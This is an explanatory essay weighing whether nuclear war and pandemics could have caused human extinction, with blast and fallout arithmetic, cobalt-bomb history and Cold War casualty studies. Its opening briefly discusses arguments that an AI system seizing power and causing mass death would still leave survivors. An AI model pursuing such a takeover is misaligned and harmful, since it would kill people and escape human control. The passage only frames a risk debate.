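# Whether nuclear war and past pandemics were ever extinction-level threats

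## What would make a threat extinction-level

When people ask whether a technology could end the human species, they most often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear war and pandemics. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and nine countries now hold about 12,000 of them. Epidemic disease is older than writing. Humanity has survived both so far, but people who worry about AI and people who don't disagree about how much weight to give that record.

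*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explanatory page on AI safety, sets out one side's argument for calm. Humans have outlived every disaster so far, and even a global nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, so an AI system that seized power and caused mass death would probably leave survivors too. The page also cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest on threats to humanity, who reported that the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly all humans is "incredibly difficult".

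A related argument concerns how humanity handles threats more than how well it can survive them. *People will try to make ASI*, a set of personal notes on artificial superintelligence, is written partly as a debate between two invented characters. One predicts that people will coordinate in time, because small AI catastrophes will come before large ones and nobody wants to die. The other disagrees, and starts from humanity's handling of nuclear missiles, pandemics and climate change when guessing how responsibly it would handle AI.

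The usual reply to the argument from survival is that neither nuclear weapons nor any past pandemic could have killed everyone, so surviving them shows little about a technology that might. Oddly, both sides can use the same fact. If killing everyone is very hard, the optimist concludes that AI would fail at it as well, while the pessimist concludes that humanity has never faced a real test. A good deal therefore depends on whether the fact is true, and on why. (Some calm about AI has nothing to do with survival. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) played down the urgency of the danger because its authors thought AI systems were still far from threatening anyone's existence, which is a judgement about the technology of mid-2025.)

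The comparison became famous on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" belongs among the world's priorities, next to "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The sentence uses the word "extinction" only for AI, so a person could sign it without believing that pandemics or nuclear war could wipe out humanity. The press release's headline was looser, and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

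### Extinction, catastrophe and the chance of each

Extinction means that every human dies, or that so many die that the survivors eventually die out too. A disaster could therefore cause extinction even if thousands of people lived for years afterward.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Writers use different minimum death tolls, but a tenth of the world's people, about 820 million today, is a workable one.

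An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects short of extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Someone who calls nuclear war an existential risk may therefore mean that it could kill everyone, or only that the survivors might never rebuild, and evidence against one claim does not refute the other.

An extinction-level threat is a hazard with a non-negligible chance of causing extinction if it occurs in full. People tend to confuse this chance, the conditional extinction probability, with the chance that the hazard occurs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large nuclear war has a 20 percent chance of happening this century and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the human species if it happens. The chance that nuclear war causes extinction this century is then 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Whether nuclear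 war counts as an extinction-level threat depends only on the 1 in 1,000, however likely or unlikely the war is.

The distinction also changes what the historical record can show. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since two bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945. Those eight decades are evidence about the 20 percent chance of a nuclear war, but not about the 1 in 1,000 chance that such a war would cause extinction, because no such war has happened. Several pandemics did run their full course, so the record is direct evidence of what natural diseases do once they spread, though not of what an engineered one would do.

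### How far mass death is from extinction

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. The table shows how many would remain after a disaster that killed a given share of them.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of today's 8.2 billion people would be by far the worst event in history, but the 3.2 billion survivors would outnumber the world's population in 1960. One that killed 99 percent of humanity would still leave about as many people as now live in Germany. Each additional nine in the percentage killed, as in 99.9 percent, divides the number of survivors by ten, and it would take nearly ten nines to leave one person alive. People use phrases such as "the end of humanity" for this entire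 range, so a very high estimate of deaths isn't by itself a claim about extinction.

Percentages like these can mislead because they suggest that a hazard kills evenly across the population. If each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, about 8,200 people would live, and the chance of nobody surviving would be negligible. Real disasters are much less even, and may kill everyone in one place and nobody in another. A single refuge, meaning a place whose inhabitants could survive a catastrophe that kills most people elsewhere, limits the total death toll. If 8.2 million people live where the hazard cannot reach them, the death toll cannot exceed 99.9 percent.

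A hazard can cause extinction in roughly two ways. It can kill everyone in every inhabited place, including islands, polar stations and submarines. Or it can leave too few survivors to sustain a population, or surroundings that cannot support them.

The table counts survivors only on the day the killing stops. What happens afterwards depends on food, injuries, whether people can find one another, and whether the group exceeds the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a stated chance of persisting for a stated time. The same number of survivors can be in very different situations. A group of 820,000 people on good farmland could form a small country, but if they were scattered over the continents in bands of fifty, there would be 16,400 bands, many of which might never meet another.

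### The arsenals of 1960, 1986 and 2026

Whether nuclear war was *ever* an extinction-level threat is harder to answer than whether it is one now, because the weapons have changed so much. Warhead counts, the familiar measure, don't reflect most of that change. The other measure is yield, the energy an explosion releases, which is expressed as the weight of the explosive TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is 1,000,000 tons.

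*The Nuclear Arms Race in Facts and Figures* (Cochran, Arkin and Norris, 1987) gives the yield of a 1,000-pound Second World War bomb as 0.00025 kilotons, since about half its weight was explosive. The smallest American nuclear weapons, at about 0.01 kilotons, were 40 times as powerful. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, according to NTI's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, equal to 60,000 of the 1,000-pound bombs. The largest weapon the United States ever deployed, the B-41, had a yield of 25 megatons, nearly 1,700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

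The total yield of the US nuclear stockpile peaked in 1960, according to the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which covers every year from 1945 to 1994. In 1953 the country had 1,169 weapons with a total yield of 73 megatons. Thermonuclear weapons, which draw much of their energy from fusion, then entered the stockpile in large numbers, and by 1960 it held 18,638 weapons with a total yield of 20,491 megatons, an average of 1.1 megatons each. A year later the number of weapons had risen to 22,229, but the total yield had dropped by almost half, to 10,948 megatons. Cochran and colleagues attribute the decline to the arrival of missiles, which carried lighter and more accurate warheads, and to the retirement of bombers.

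The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons at that point. Cochran and colleagues count 450 strategic warheads at the end of 1960, nearly all on bombers. They give no yield for these warheads, but even if they were as powerful as the average American one, they would have added only about 500 megatons.

The same researchers estimate that the Soviet total overtook the American one in 1967 and peaked at about 20,300 megatons in 1975. Between 1965 and 1983, the two countries' combined total was highest in 1974, at about 28,000 megatons. Warhead counts peaked in different years. The American count peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains the American warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world count peaked at about 70,300 in 1986.

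The Department of Energy puts the American stockpile in 1986 at 5,415 megatons. The last Soviet estimate from Cochran and colleagues is 13,468 megatons for 1983, after eight years of decline. If the Soviet total was still at that level in 1986, the two stockpiles together came to about 19,000 megatons, well below the sum for 1974, even though the world had more warheads than ever.

The American figures are more reliable than the Soviet ones because they are official. Before the government released them, Cochran and colleagues used open literature to estimate the 1960 peak at about 19,000 megatons, which was only about 7 percent too low. Nobody has been able to check their Soviet estimates in the same way. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) warns of considerable uncertainty in data of this kind, but agrees that Soviet megatonnage was much larger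 than American megatonnage in the later Cold War.

The latest count, in Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, is far smaller. It estimates that there were 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, of which 2,442 were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 were available for use and had a combined yield of about 2,033 megatons, equal to about 135,500 Hiroshima bombs. Russia had 971 megatons of this total, the United States 679 and China 306. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also counts 9,745 usable warheads.

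| Date | Warheads | Total yield | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, United States only | 18,638 | 20,491 megatons | 1.1 megatons |
| 1986, world | about 70,300 | about 19,000 megatons (United States and Soviet Union) | under 0.3 megatons |
| Start of 2026, world | 12,187, of which 9,745 usable | 2,033 megatons (usable warheads) | 0.2 megatons |

Since 1986 the number of warheads has fallen by about five-sixths. Total yield has fallen further, to about 7 percent of its 1974 level. But according to Norwegian People's Aid, the number of usable warheads has risen every year since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272.

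Which of these arsenals was the most dangerous to the species depends on how a nuclear war would kill people far from the targets. Radioactive fallout depends heavily on megatons, specifically the part of the yield that comes from splitting atoms, which suggests that the danger from fallout was greatest between 1960 and the mid-1970s. Nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, depends more on how many cities burn. Many medium-sized warheads can set more cities alight than a few enormous ones, so the danger from nuclear winter looks greater in the 1980s. Even if a nuclear war fought with the arsenal of 2026 could not cause extinction, one fought in 1960, 1974 or 1986 might have.

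The world's population has also grown. In 1960 it was about 3 billion, so a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would have left 300,000 alive, compared with 820,000 today. Population size matters even more for the great plagues of the past, which struck a much smaller humanity, though groups of people then had far less contact with each other.

### What the evidence has to settle

Three questions decide whether nuclear war or a pandemic was ever an extinction-level threat, and what it means that humanity is still here.

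- How many people could the hazard kill? For nuclear weapons the answer has to come from physics, war plans and simulations, because the event has not occurred. For disease there are death records, though the older ones are poor.
- Would the survivors persist? A death toll of 99 percent settles nothing until someone shows whether the remaining 82 million could feed themselves and raise children, and the same question gets harder with every further nine.
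- What does survival prove? If a hazard could not have killed everyone, the species would have survived it whether people managed it well or badly, and its survival is no evidence of good management. If the hazard could have killed everyone, survival might be evidence of skill, or of luck, and there is the further difficulty that nobody would be left to record the cases that went the other way.

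## Physical calculations: blast, fallout and cobalt bombs

A simple first check on whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone directly is to compare the area they could destroy or contaminate with the area where people live. The answer is fairly clear for blast, but for fallout it depends on wind, shelter and time.

### Blast

NUKEMAP, an online simulator of nuclear explosions, puts the area in which a one-megaton weapon knocks down most houses at about 155 km², a circle with a radius of 7 km. Suppose 14,000 such weapons exploded, about the number of warheads in the world around 2020, and no two circles overlapped. They would destroy 14,000 × 155 = 2.17 million km². The Earth has about 149 million km² of land, so the blast would reach about 1.5 percent of it. (Some versions of this calculation compare the result with 510 million km², but that is the planet's whole surface, oceans included.)

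Urban area is a better comparison because people are concentrated in cities. By one estimate, cities cover 2 percent of the Earth. That is 10.2 million km² if it means the whole surface, or about 3 million km² if it means only the land, which seems more sensible. With 70,000 warheads, roughly the world total in 1986, the blast area rises to 10.9 million km², more than either figure. On this crude test, the Cold War arsenals could have destroyed every city on Earth.

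The test assumes that every warhead yields one megaton, which few did by the 1980s. Blast area also grows more slowly than yield. Hans Bethe, wartime head of theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explained in a radio discussion that a bomb 1,000 times as powerful has ten times the range and destroys 100 times the area (*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Area therefore grows as yield to the power of two-thirds. The table applies that rule to the average yields of real arsenals. Its areas are upper limits, because they assume that every weapon explodes and that no blast circles overlap.

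| Arsenal | Warheads | Average yield | Blast area | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960 | 18,638 | 1.1 megatons | 3.1 million km² | 2% |
| World, 1986 | about 70,300 | under 0.3 megatons | 4.5 million km² | 3% |
| World, 2026 (usable) | 9,745 | 0.2 megatons | 0.5 million km² | 0.4% |

The 1986 total still exceeds 3 million km², so an attacker who controlled every warhead and aimed only at cities might have come close to flattening them all. No government planned anything like that. Planners aimed many warheads at missile silos, airfields and command posts, often several at the same target, and both sides expected to lose weapons before they could fire them. Brian Martin wrote in *The global health effects of nuclear war* (1982) that he knew of no plan to systematically bomb the largest cities in India, Southeast Asia or China.

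Many people inside the 155 km² would also survive. According to Martin, a one-megaton explosion kills almost everyone within 2 km, even in shelters, but beyond 10 km the risk of death is very small, even for people without special protection. A circle of 2 km radius covers 12.6 km², about a twelfth of the 155 km².

The popular idea of "overkill", that the superpowers could kill everyone several times over, came from a different calculation, which Martin reconstructed. If the Hiroshima bomb (he put it at 13 kilotons) killed 130,000 people, it killed ten people for every ton of explosive power. At that rate, a war of 4,000 megatons would kill 40 billion people, nearly ten times the population at the time. Martin objected that, by the same logic, the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone ten times. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful could have killed at most the 250,000 or so people who were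 in Hiroshima. Scaling up from that hypothetical bomb gives a death toll of about 2 percent of humanity, though neither this number nor the 40 billion is a forecast.

### Fallout and its decay

Fallout covers far more ground than blast. A one-megaton weapon that explodes at ground level contaminates about 8,000 km² so badly that, one hour after the explosion, an unsheltered person there would receive at least one sievert of radiation an hour. (A dose of four or five sieverts received at once kills about half the people exposed.) For 14,000 such weapons, the total is 112 million km², equal to about a fifth of the Earth's surface or three-quarters of its land.

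If the contaminated area is roughly proportional to yield, the American stockpile of 1960 could have contaminated 164 million km² and the two superpowers' stockpiles of 1974 about 224 million km², both more than all the land on Earth. The usable warheads of 2026 could contaminate about 16 million km², a ninth of the land. Area alone therefore can't rule out extinction by fallout at the Cold War peak, so the case against it has to rest on how fallout behaves.

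Most of the radioactivity disappears quickly. Martin gives the usual rule of thumb that the radiation rate drops tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. Compared with the rate at one hour, the rate is a tenth at seven hours, a hundredth at two days (about 7 × 7 hours) and a thousandth at two weeks. After about six months, the decline is faster than this.

Under this rule, the dose rate falls as time to the power of −1.2. If someone is exposed to one sievert an hour at the end of the first hour, their total dose from then until hour *t* is 5 × (1 − *t*^−0.2) sieverts. The last column of the table assumes a basement that cuts radiation tenfold. Martin thought the basements of most American houses would do this (*The fate of extinction arguments*, 1983).

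| Time after explosion | Dose rate outdoors | Total dose outdoors | Total dose in a basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 sievert an hour | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 0.1 | 1.6 sieverts | 0.16 sieverts |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 2.7 sieverts | 0.27 sieverts |
| 2 weeks | 0.001 | 3.4 sieverts | 0.34 sieverts |

A person who stayed outdoors for the whole two weeks would be in serious danger. The same person in the basement would receive less than half a sievert, a dose that often causes no obvious symptoms. Nearly half of the outdoor dose comes in the first six hours, so people far enough downwind that the fallout took seven hours to arrive would avoid that part.

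These figures are for the edge of the contaminated area. Nearer the explosion, the dose rate would start at ten sieverts an hour or more across about 1,140 of the 8,000 km². People in an ordinary basement there would receive at least 3.4 sieverts in two weeks, so they would need much better shelter, such as a trench with a thick roof of earth. But even 14,000 one-megaton ground bursts would make only 16 million km² this dangerous, about a tenth of Earth's land.

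Wind would also spread fallout unevenly, in long plumes that overlap in some places, miss others and often end up over the sea. An explosion high in the air spreads blast over the widest area but leaves little local fallout, so a single war could not produce both the largest possible blast area and the largest possible fallout area. Attackers have reason to use ground bursts against silos and other hardened targets and air bursts against cities.

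### Why global fallout is weaker

All of this concerns local fallout, the material that lands within about a day. Finer particles stay up longer. Those in the lower atmosphere mostly come down with rain over days to months, within 10 or 15 degrees of latitude of the explosion. Explosions above about a megaton also send particles into the stratosphere, where they can drift for months or years and reach any part of the globe. By then they are much less dangerous. Martin estimated that after a year, about how long a sizable amount of material takes to cross from the northern to the southern stratosphere, the radioactivity is less than a hundred-thousandth of its level one hour after the explosion.

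Weapons tests provide measurements for estimating the fallout dose from a nuclear war. Atmospheric tests in the 1950s and early 1960s had a total yield of 430 megatons. By Martin's figures, they gave people in the Northern Hemisphere an average of about 0.002 sieverts over 30 years, and people in the Southern Hemisphere about a third of that. At the same dose per megaton, a 4,000-megaton war would give people in the Northern Hemisphere an average of about 0.02 sieverts, a two-hundredth of the dose that can kill half the people exposed.

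If the superpowers had exploded all 28,000 megatons they held in 1974, the same scaling gives an average dose of about 0.13 sieverts, spread over decades. That is about a thirtieth of the lethal dose of four sieverts, which would have required some 860,000 megatons. This estimate is rough. Martin warned that smaller warheads leave more of their debris in the lower atmosphere, which raises the dose near the war and lowers it elsewhere, and that thousands of explosions together might alter the circulation of the air. But the estimate would have to be about thirty times too low to matter for extinction.

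A small radiation dose to billions of people can still kill many of them. Martin calculated between 600,000 and 1.7 million additional cancer deaths over 50 years or more, and thought the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Direct hits on nuclear power stations would add longer-lived material, which becomes more dangerous than a bomb's own fallout after a few days. In 1982 most large reactors were in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, so most of the extra deaths would have been in countries likely to be in the war anyway.

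In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) found two serious arguments that radiation could cause human extinction. Ernest Sternglass, an American physicist, had outlined one based on genetic damage from strontium-90, a longer-lived product of nuclear explosions, but hardly any other scientists accepted it. Bernard Feld, another physicist, had argued in 1976 that enough warheads could release a lethal dose of radiation worldwide. Feld's arithmetic is sound, but according to Martin, his scenario required at least ten times the stockpiles of the day, and even then many people would have been in areas with less fallout.

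### Schell's case for extinction and Martin's reply

The most influential case for extinction was *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), by the American journalist Jonathan Schell. Schell thought there was a good chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end the human species. Martin, who was active in the peace movement, had already argued against such claims, and he wrote a direct reply to the book in March 1983. He had read the same scientific sources as Schell and was perplexed by Schell's conclusion.

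Schell began with "outright slaughter" by blast, fire and local fallout. He imagined 10,000 megatons exploding in ground bursts spread evenly over the United States, exposing every part of the country to 10,000 rads, or about 100 sieverts. Martin objected that many weapons would explode in the air, that fallout comes down unevenly and that buildings give protection. The uneven fallout matters most, because under Schell's assumption a basement that cut the dose tenfold would still let through 10 sieverts, enough to kill most people sheltering there. With real fallout patterns, Martin expected at least several tens of millions of Americans to survive.

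Martin also doubted that the Soviet Union could deliver such an attack, because he put its stockpile at about 7,500 megatons and thought that less than half of that would reach the United States. The later estimate from Cochran and colleagues suggests that his stockpile figure was too low, but his argument about the rest of the world doesn't depend on it. He reasoned that to kill most people on Earth in the way Schell described, an attacker would need 10,000 megatons or more for the United States, as much again for Europe, as much again for China, and so on. The 28,000 megatons that the two sides held in 1974 would have run out before the third attack was complete, even if every weapon had worked perfectly and served a single plan. Schell had avoided this difficulty by asserting that "tens of megatons" would annihilate most European countries, a claim for which Martin could find no support.

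Most of the other dangers on Schell's list, such as blinded animals and scorched crops, followed from a loss of ozone, which Martin thought unlikely now that warheads were smaller. Martin conceded that the effects might still combine in unforeseen ways, or that scientists might have overlooked something, and gave as an example the finding, published in 1982, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight.

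Martin expected a major war to kill 400 to 450 million people directly and perhaps several hundred million more through famine, epidemics and economic collapse. About 4 billion people would survive, most of them physically unharmed. His case is strong on blast and radiation but weaker on hunger, because he expected starvation mainly in the heavily bombed regions, and later simulations of soot and cooling challenged that assumption.

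Schell and Martin also disagreed about how to treat uncertainty over extinction. Schell thought extinction so much worse than any lesser massacre that a real possibility of it demanded a complete reordering of world politics. Martin wanted evidence before anyone claimed that everyone would die, and he thought exaggeration led people to despair or appeal to governments when they should be organising. Schell's view is a reason to take a small chance of extinction very seriously, but it is not evidence that the chance is large.

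### The cobalt bomb

The calculations so far concern weapons that governments designed to destroy targets. They don't cover a weapon designed to kill everyone. In the February 1950 broadcast with Bethe, Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the original atomic bomb project, raised the possibility of such a weapon.

Bethe had worried that large numbers of hydrogen bombs might poison the air with radioactive carbon. Szilard replied that it would take a great many ordinary hydrogen bombs to do that, but that someone could deliberately design one to produce far more dangerous fallout. He imagined a radioactive element that lived for about five years and settled over the whole Earth as dust. He calculated that exploding about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, the bomb's fuel, would make enough of it to kill everybody. That much fuel could release tens of thousands of megatons if all of it fused.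 Szilard didn't name the element in the broadcast, but the idea soon became known as the cobalt bomb, after cobalt-60, a radioactive form with a half-life of about 5.3 years.

Cobalt-60 is frightening because of its long half-life. Ordinary fallout loses 99.9 percent of its intensity in two weeks, while cobalt-60 loses about half a percent in that time and needs some 53 years to lose 99.9 percent. It would still be dangerous after the wind had carried it around the world, and few people could stay sheltered until it decayed.

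The same slow decay makes cobalt fallout weaker than ordinary fallout at first. According to *Cobalt-60 Bombs*, a US Atomic Energy Commission article in *Health Physics*, ordinary fission products near an explosion could release up to 40 times as much energy as the cobalt in the first month. Over the period from the second day until 35 years later, the cobalt could release about six times as much as the fission products. Someone exposed to cobalt fallout would receive only about an eighth of the lifetime dose in the first year, and the body withstands a slow dose better than a sudden one.

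James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked Szilard's idea and published his results later in 1950. He thought that a bomb that came close to killing everyone might be possible within five or ten years, at a cost of between $4 billion and $40 billion. The higher figure was more than an eighth of American national output at the time. But he doubted that the bomb could kill the last human being. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) summarized the exchange by saying that the explosion would leave "some areas relatively uncontaminated, some people relatively alive". A newspaper summary headlined *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report* went slightly further than Arnold had. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many other scientists already feared exaggerated claims would cause public panic.

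In the early 1960s, the physicist W. H. Clark calculated that about 50,000 megatons of cobalt bombs would in theory give off enough lasting radiation to kill everyone, according to Time's *Fy for Doomsday*. That is nearly two and a half times the American stockpile at its peak and about 25 times the usable arsenals of 2026. Clark still expected some people to survive in deep caves or shelters and come out to start again.

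*Cobalt-60 Bombs* estimates a theoretical lifetime dose of 0.17 roentgens per megaton in the worst-affected band, between 30 and 60 degrees north. At Clark's total of 50,000 megatons, a person who never took cover would receive about 85 sieverts (100 roentgens is about one sievert). Rain, soil and buildings could cut that by up to a factor of ten, to 8.5 sieverts over several decades, with about one sievert in the first year. Many people could survive that first year, although their lifetime dose would still be very dangerous. Cleaning up contaminated ground would lower the dose further, and people outside the band would receive less to begin with. Clark's total therefore seems to be near the threshold for extinction, and the outcome would depend on how unevenly the cobalt fell and how well people sheltered.

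Physics does not prevent a cobalt arsenal from exceeding that border. The dose rises in proportion to the tonnage, and *Cobalt-60 Bombs* acknowledges that a large enough assumed total would be lethal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, stresses that bombs kept underground or carried by ship don't have to fit on a missile, so there is almost no upper limit to their size. It regards a cobalt bomb arms race as one of the more plausible ways to risk extinction. Both positions are right about the physics. A large enough cobalt arsenal might have been an extinction-level threat, but only a great power could have built it.

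### Doomsday machines

Harrison Brown, the chemist who chaired the 1950 broadcast, asked whether any nation would rather kill everyone than lose a war. Szilard didn't know, but he thought both superpowers might threaten to. A country close to defeat could announce that it would detonate its bombs if the enemy came any further, and the enemy would hardly dare to test the threat. The bombs could therefore make a country invincible even if nobody wanted to use them.

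Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took up the same logic in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. It would be a frightening, cheap and credible deterrent, but Kahn used it to show that these qualities were not enough, because nobody could control the machine once something went wrong. Any accident or misunderstanding could cause human extinction.

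As far as is publicly known, no state has built a doomsday machine or a cobalt bomb. Britain put a small amount of cobalt in a test device in Australia in 1957, but only as a tracer to measure the explosion, and didn't repeat the experiment. In 1954 Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a single 10,000-megaton weapon, code-named Sundial, which the United States never built. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Those missiles carried ordinary nuclear warheads, so Perimeter could do no more damage than the existing Soviet arsenal, though people often call it a doomsday machine.

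The most recent candidate is Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon. According to a design document leaked in 2015, it would create "wide areas of radioactive contamination". A Russian government newspaper speculated that the warhead would contain cobalt, but no public evidence has confirmed this. Even with cobalt, the leaked yield of many tens of megatons would be hundreds of times smaller than Clark's calculation requires.

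### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first bomb existed, physicists considered a much more direct route to extinction. In 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. A single bomb would then have killed everyone, regardless of distance or shelter. Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely, and work on the bomb went ahead.

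Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Los Alamos report LA-602. A fire spreads only if burning produces heat faster than it escapes. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, even when they assumed nitrogen reacted far more readily than they had reason to believe.

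The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But reaching that point would have required a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, and the calculation left out a further energy loss that would have widened the margin. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By the date on the report, the United States had already exploded five nuclear weapons, the first at Alamogordo, New Mexico, 13 months earlier.

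## Official casualty studies and recovery plans

While physicists argued in public about whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone, governments made their own estimates, mostly in secret. American officials began in the late 1940s, when they expected millions of deaths. By the mid-1950s, as hydrogen bombs entered the arsenal, their estimates had risen to scores of millions. Burr (2023), who edits nuclear documents for the National Security Archive, recounts that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles didn't at first believe what he heard at a 1955 briefing and had to be briefed again. Officials wanted most of these studies to show how the two superpowers would compare after a war, so the studies counted deaths in the countries at war and seldom elsewhere.

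### Estimates for the war plans

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret body under the US National Security Council, reported every year on an imagined war with the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes its reports from 1957 to 1963. In the 1958 report's scenario, set in 1961, the Soviet Union explodes 553 weapons on the United States with a total yield of 2,186 megatons. Fires burn 169,000 square miles, lethal radiation covers up to half the country, and 50 million of 179 million Americans die. The United States retaliates with 805 bombers and 46 missiles, aimed at military targets and at every city in the communist bloc with more than 25,000 people. Moscow is hit with 100 megatons. The retaliation kills 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days, out of 952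 million.

Later reports estimated deaths on a similar scale. The 1959 report put the dead at 60 million Americans and 96 million Soviet citizens, with radiation causing more than half the deaths in each country. In July 1961 President Kennedy heard a briefing on a war that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans, along with 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. His remark to his Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race," may have followed this briefing.

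Some of the scenarios exaggerated Soviet strength. According to the Center for Public Integrity, in the 1958 report's scenario, ballistic missiles delivered 234 warheads to the United States in 1961, when the Soviet Union had about ten such missiles.

In 1960 the United States merged its separate nuclear war plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, whose first version was called SIOP-62. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes it as essentially one massive strike on military and urban-industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated its effects. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), they estimated that an attack by the full force would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, 104 million of China's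 650 million, and 2.6 million people in Poland. (The Chiefs called the Soviet toll 54 percent of the population, but 108 million is 50 percent of 217 million.) They estimated that the forces on alert alone, with about 1,700 weapons, would kill 80 million Soviet citizens.

The best-known estimate is almost three times as high. Daniel Ellsberg was a consultant on nuclear war planning in 1961. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he recalled drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs that spring, asking how many people their plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. They answered with a graph that rose from 275 million within hours to 325 million after six months. When asked about the rest of the world, they added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million in Western Europe if the wind blew fallout that way, and at least 100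 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. The parts add up to 625 million, which Ellsberg rounded to 600 million, about a fifth of humanity at the time.

Researchers haven't found the document, although Burr points out that many Pentagon records from those years remain unprocessed. The surviving report also fits poorly with Ellsberg's account. It gives 212 million dead for the Soviet Union and China together, while his graph started at 275 million, so later deaths from injury and fallout can't explain the whole difference. The 600 million figure therefore rests on the recollection of one well-placed witness. Even if it is exact, it covers only deaths from American strikes, because nobody had asked the Chiefs about Soviet retaliation.

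### Why planners left out fire

Ellsberg thought the planners underestimated the toll of the American strikes because they ignored fire, and that the true toll would have been a billion or more. He relied on the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, who found that planners had ignored fire throughout the nuclear era. By his account, firestorms from most strategic weapons would do damage out to two to five times the radius that blast destroys.

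The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) explains why planners left fire out of their damage estimates. Fire depends on the weather and building construction, so a planner who must be sure of destroying a target can't rely on it. For that purpose, underestimating the damage is safer than overestimating it. The resulting figures are closer to a minimum that the military could promise than to a forecast, and it makes little sense to read them as a maximum.

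Some officials knew that their casualty estimates were too low. Burr describes a 1969 study for arms control talks that counted only deaths from blast, and whose authors admitted that it understated the total. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) concludes that such estimates "regularly underestimated" deaths and destruction. Planners also had poor tools for counting people because they targeted bases and factories. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant* (1977) answers a White House question about how many Soviet citizens would die if the United States attacked the population directly. Brown's staff had to work out the figures by hand, from databases not designed for the purpose.

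### The Academy's study of distant countries

The US government was slower to study how a nuclear war would affect the rest of the world. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a summary for the public, acknowledged that relatively few studies had examined worldwide, long-term effects. In 1974 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for such a study. The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* came out in October 1975. It assumed a war of about 10,000 megatons and concentrated on nations far from the explosions.

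Its most striking prediction was a large loss of ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The heat of a nuclear explosion turns nitrogen and oxygen in the air into nitrogen oxides. A high-yield weapon carries these into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. According to Atomic Archive's copy of the agency's summary, the Academy's panel expected the Northern Hemisphere to lose 30 to 70 percent of its ozone and the Southern Hemisphere 20 to 40 percent, with recovery in about 3 to 10 years. People in temperate regions would suffer incapacitating sunburn. Temperatures might hardly change or might fall by a few degrees, and the panel noted that even a 1°C drop would end commercial wheat growing in Canada.

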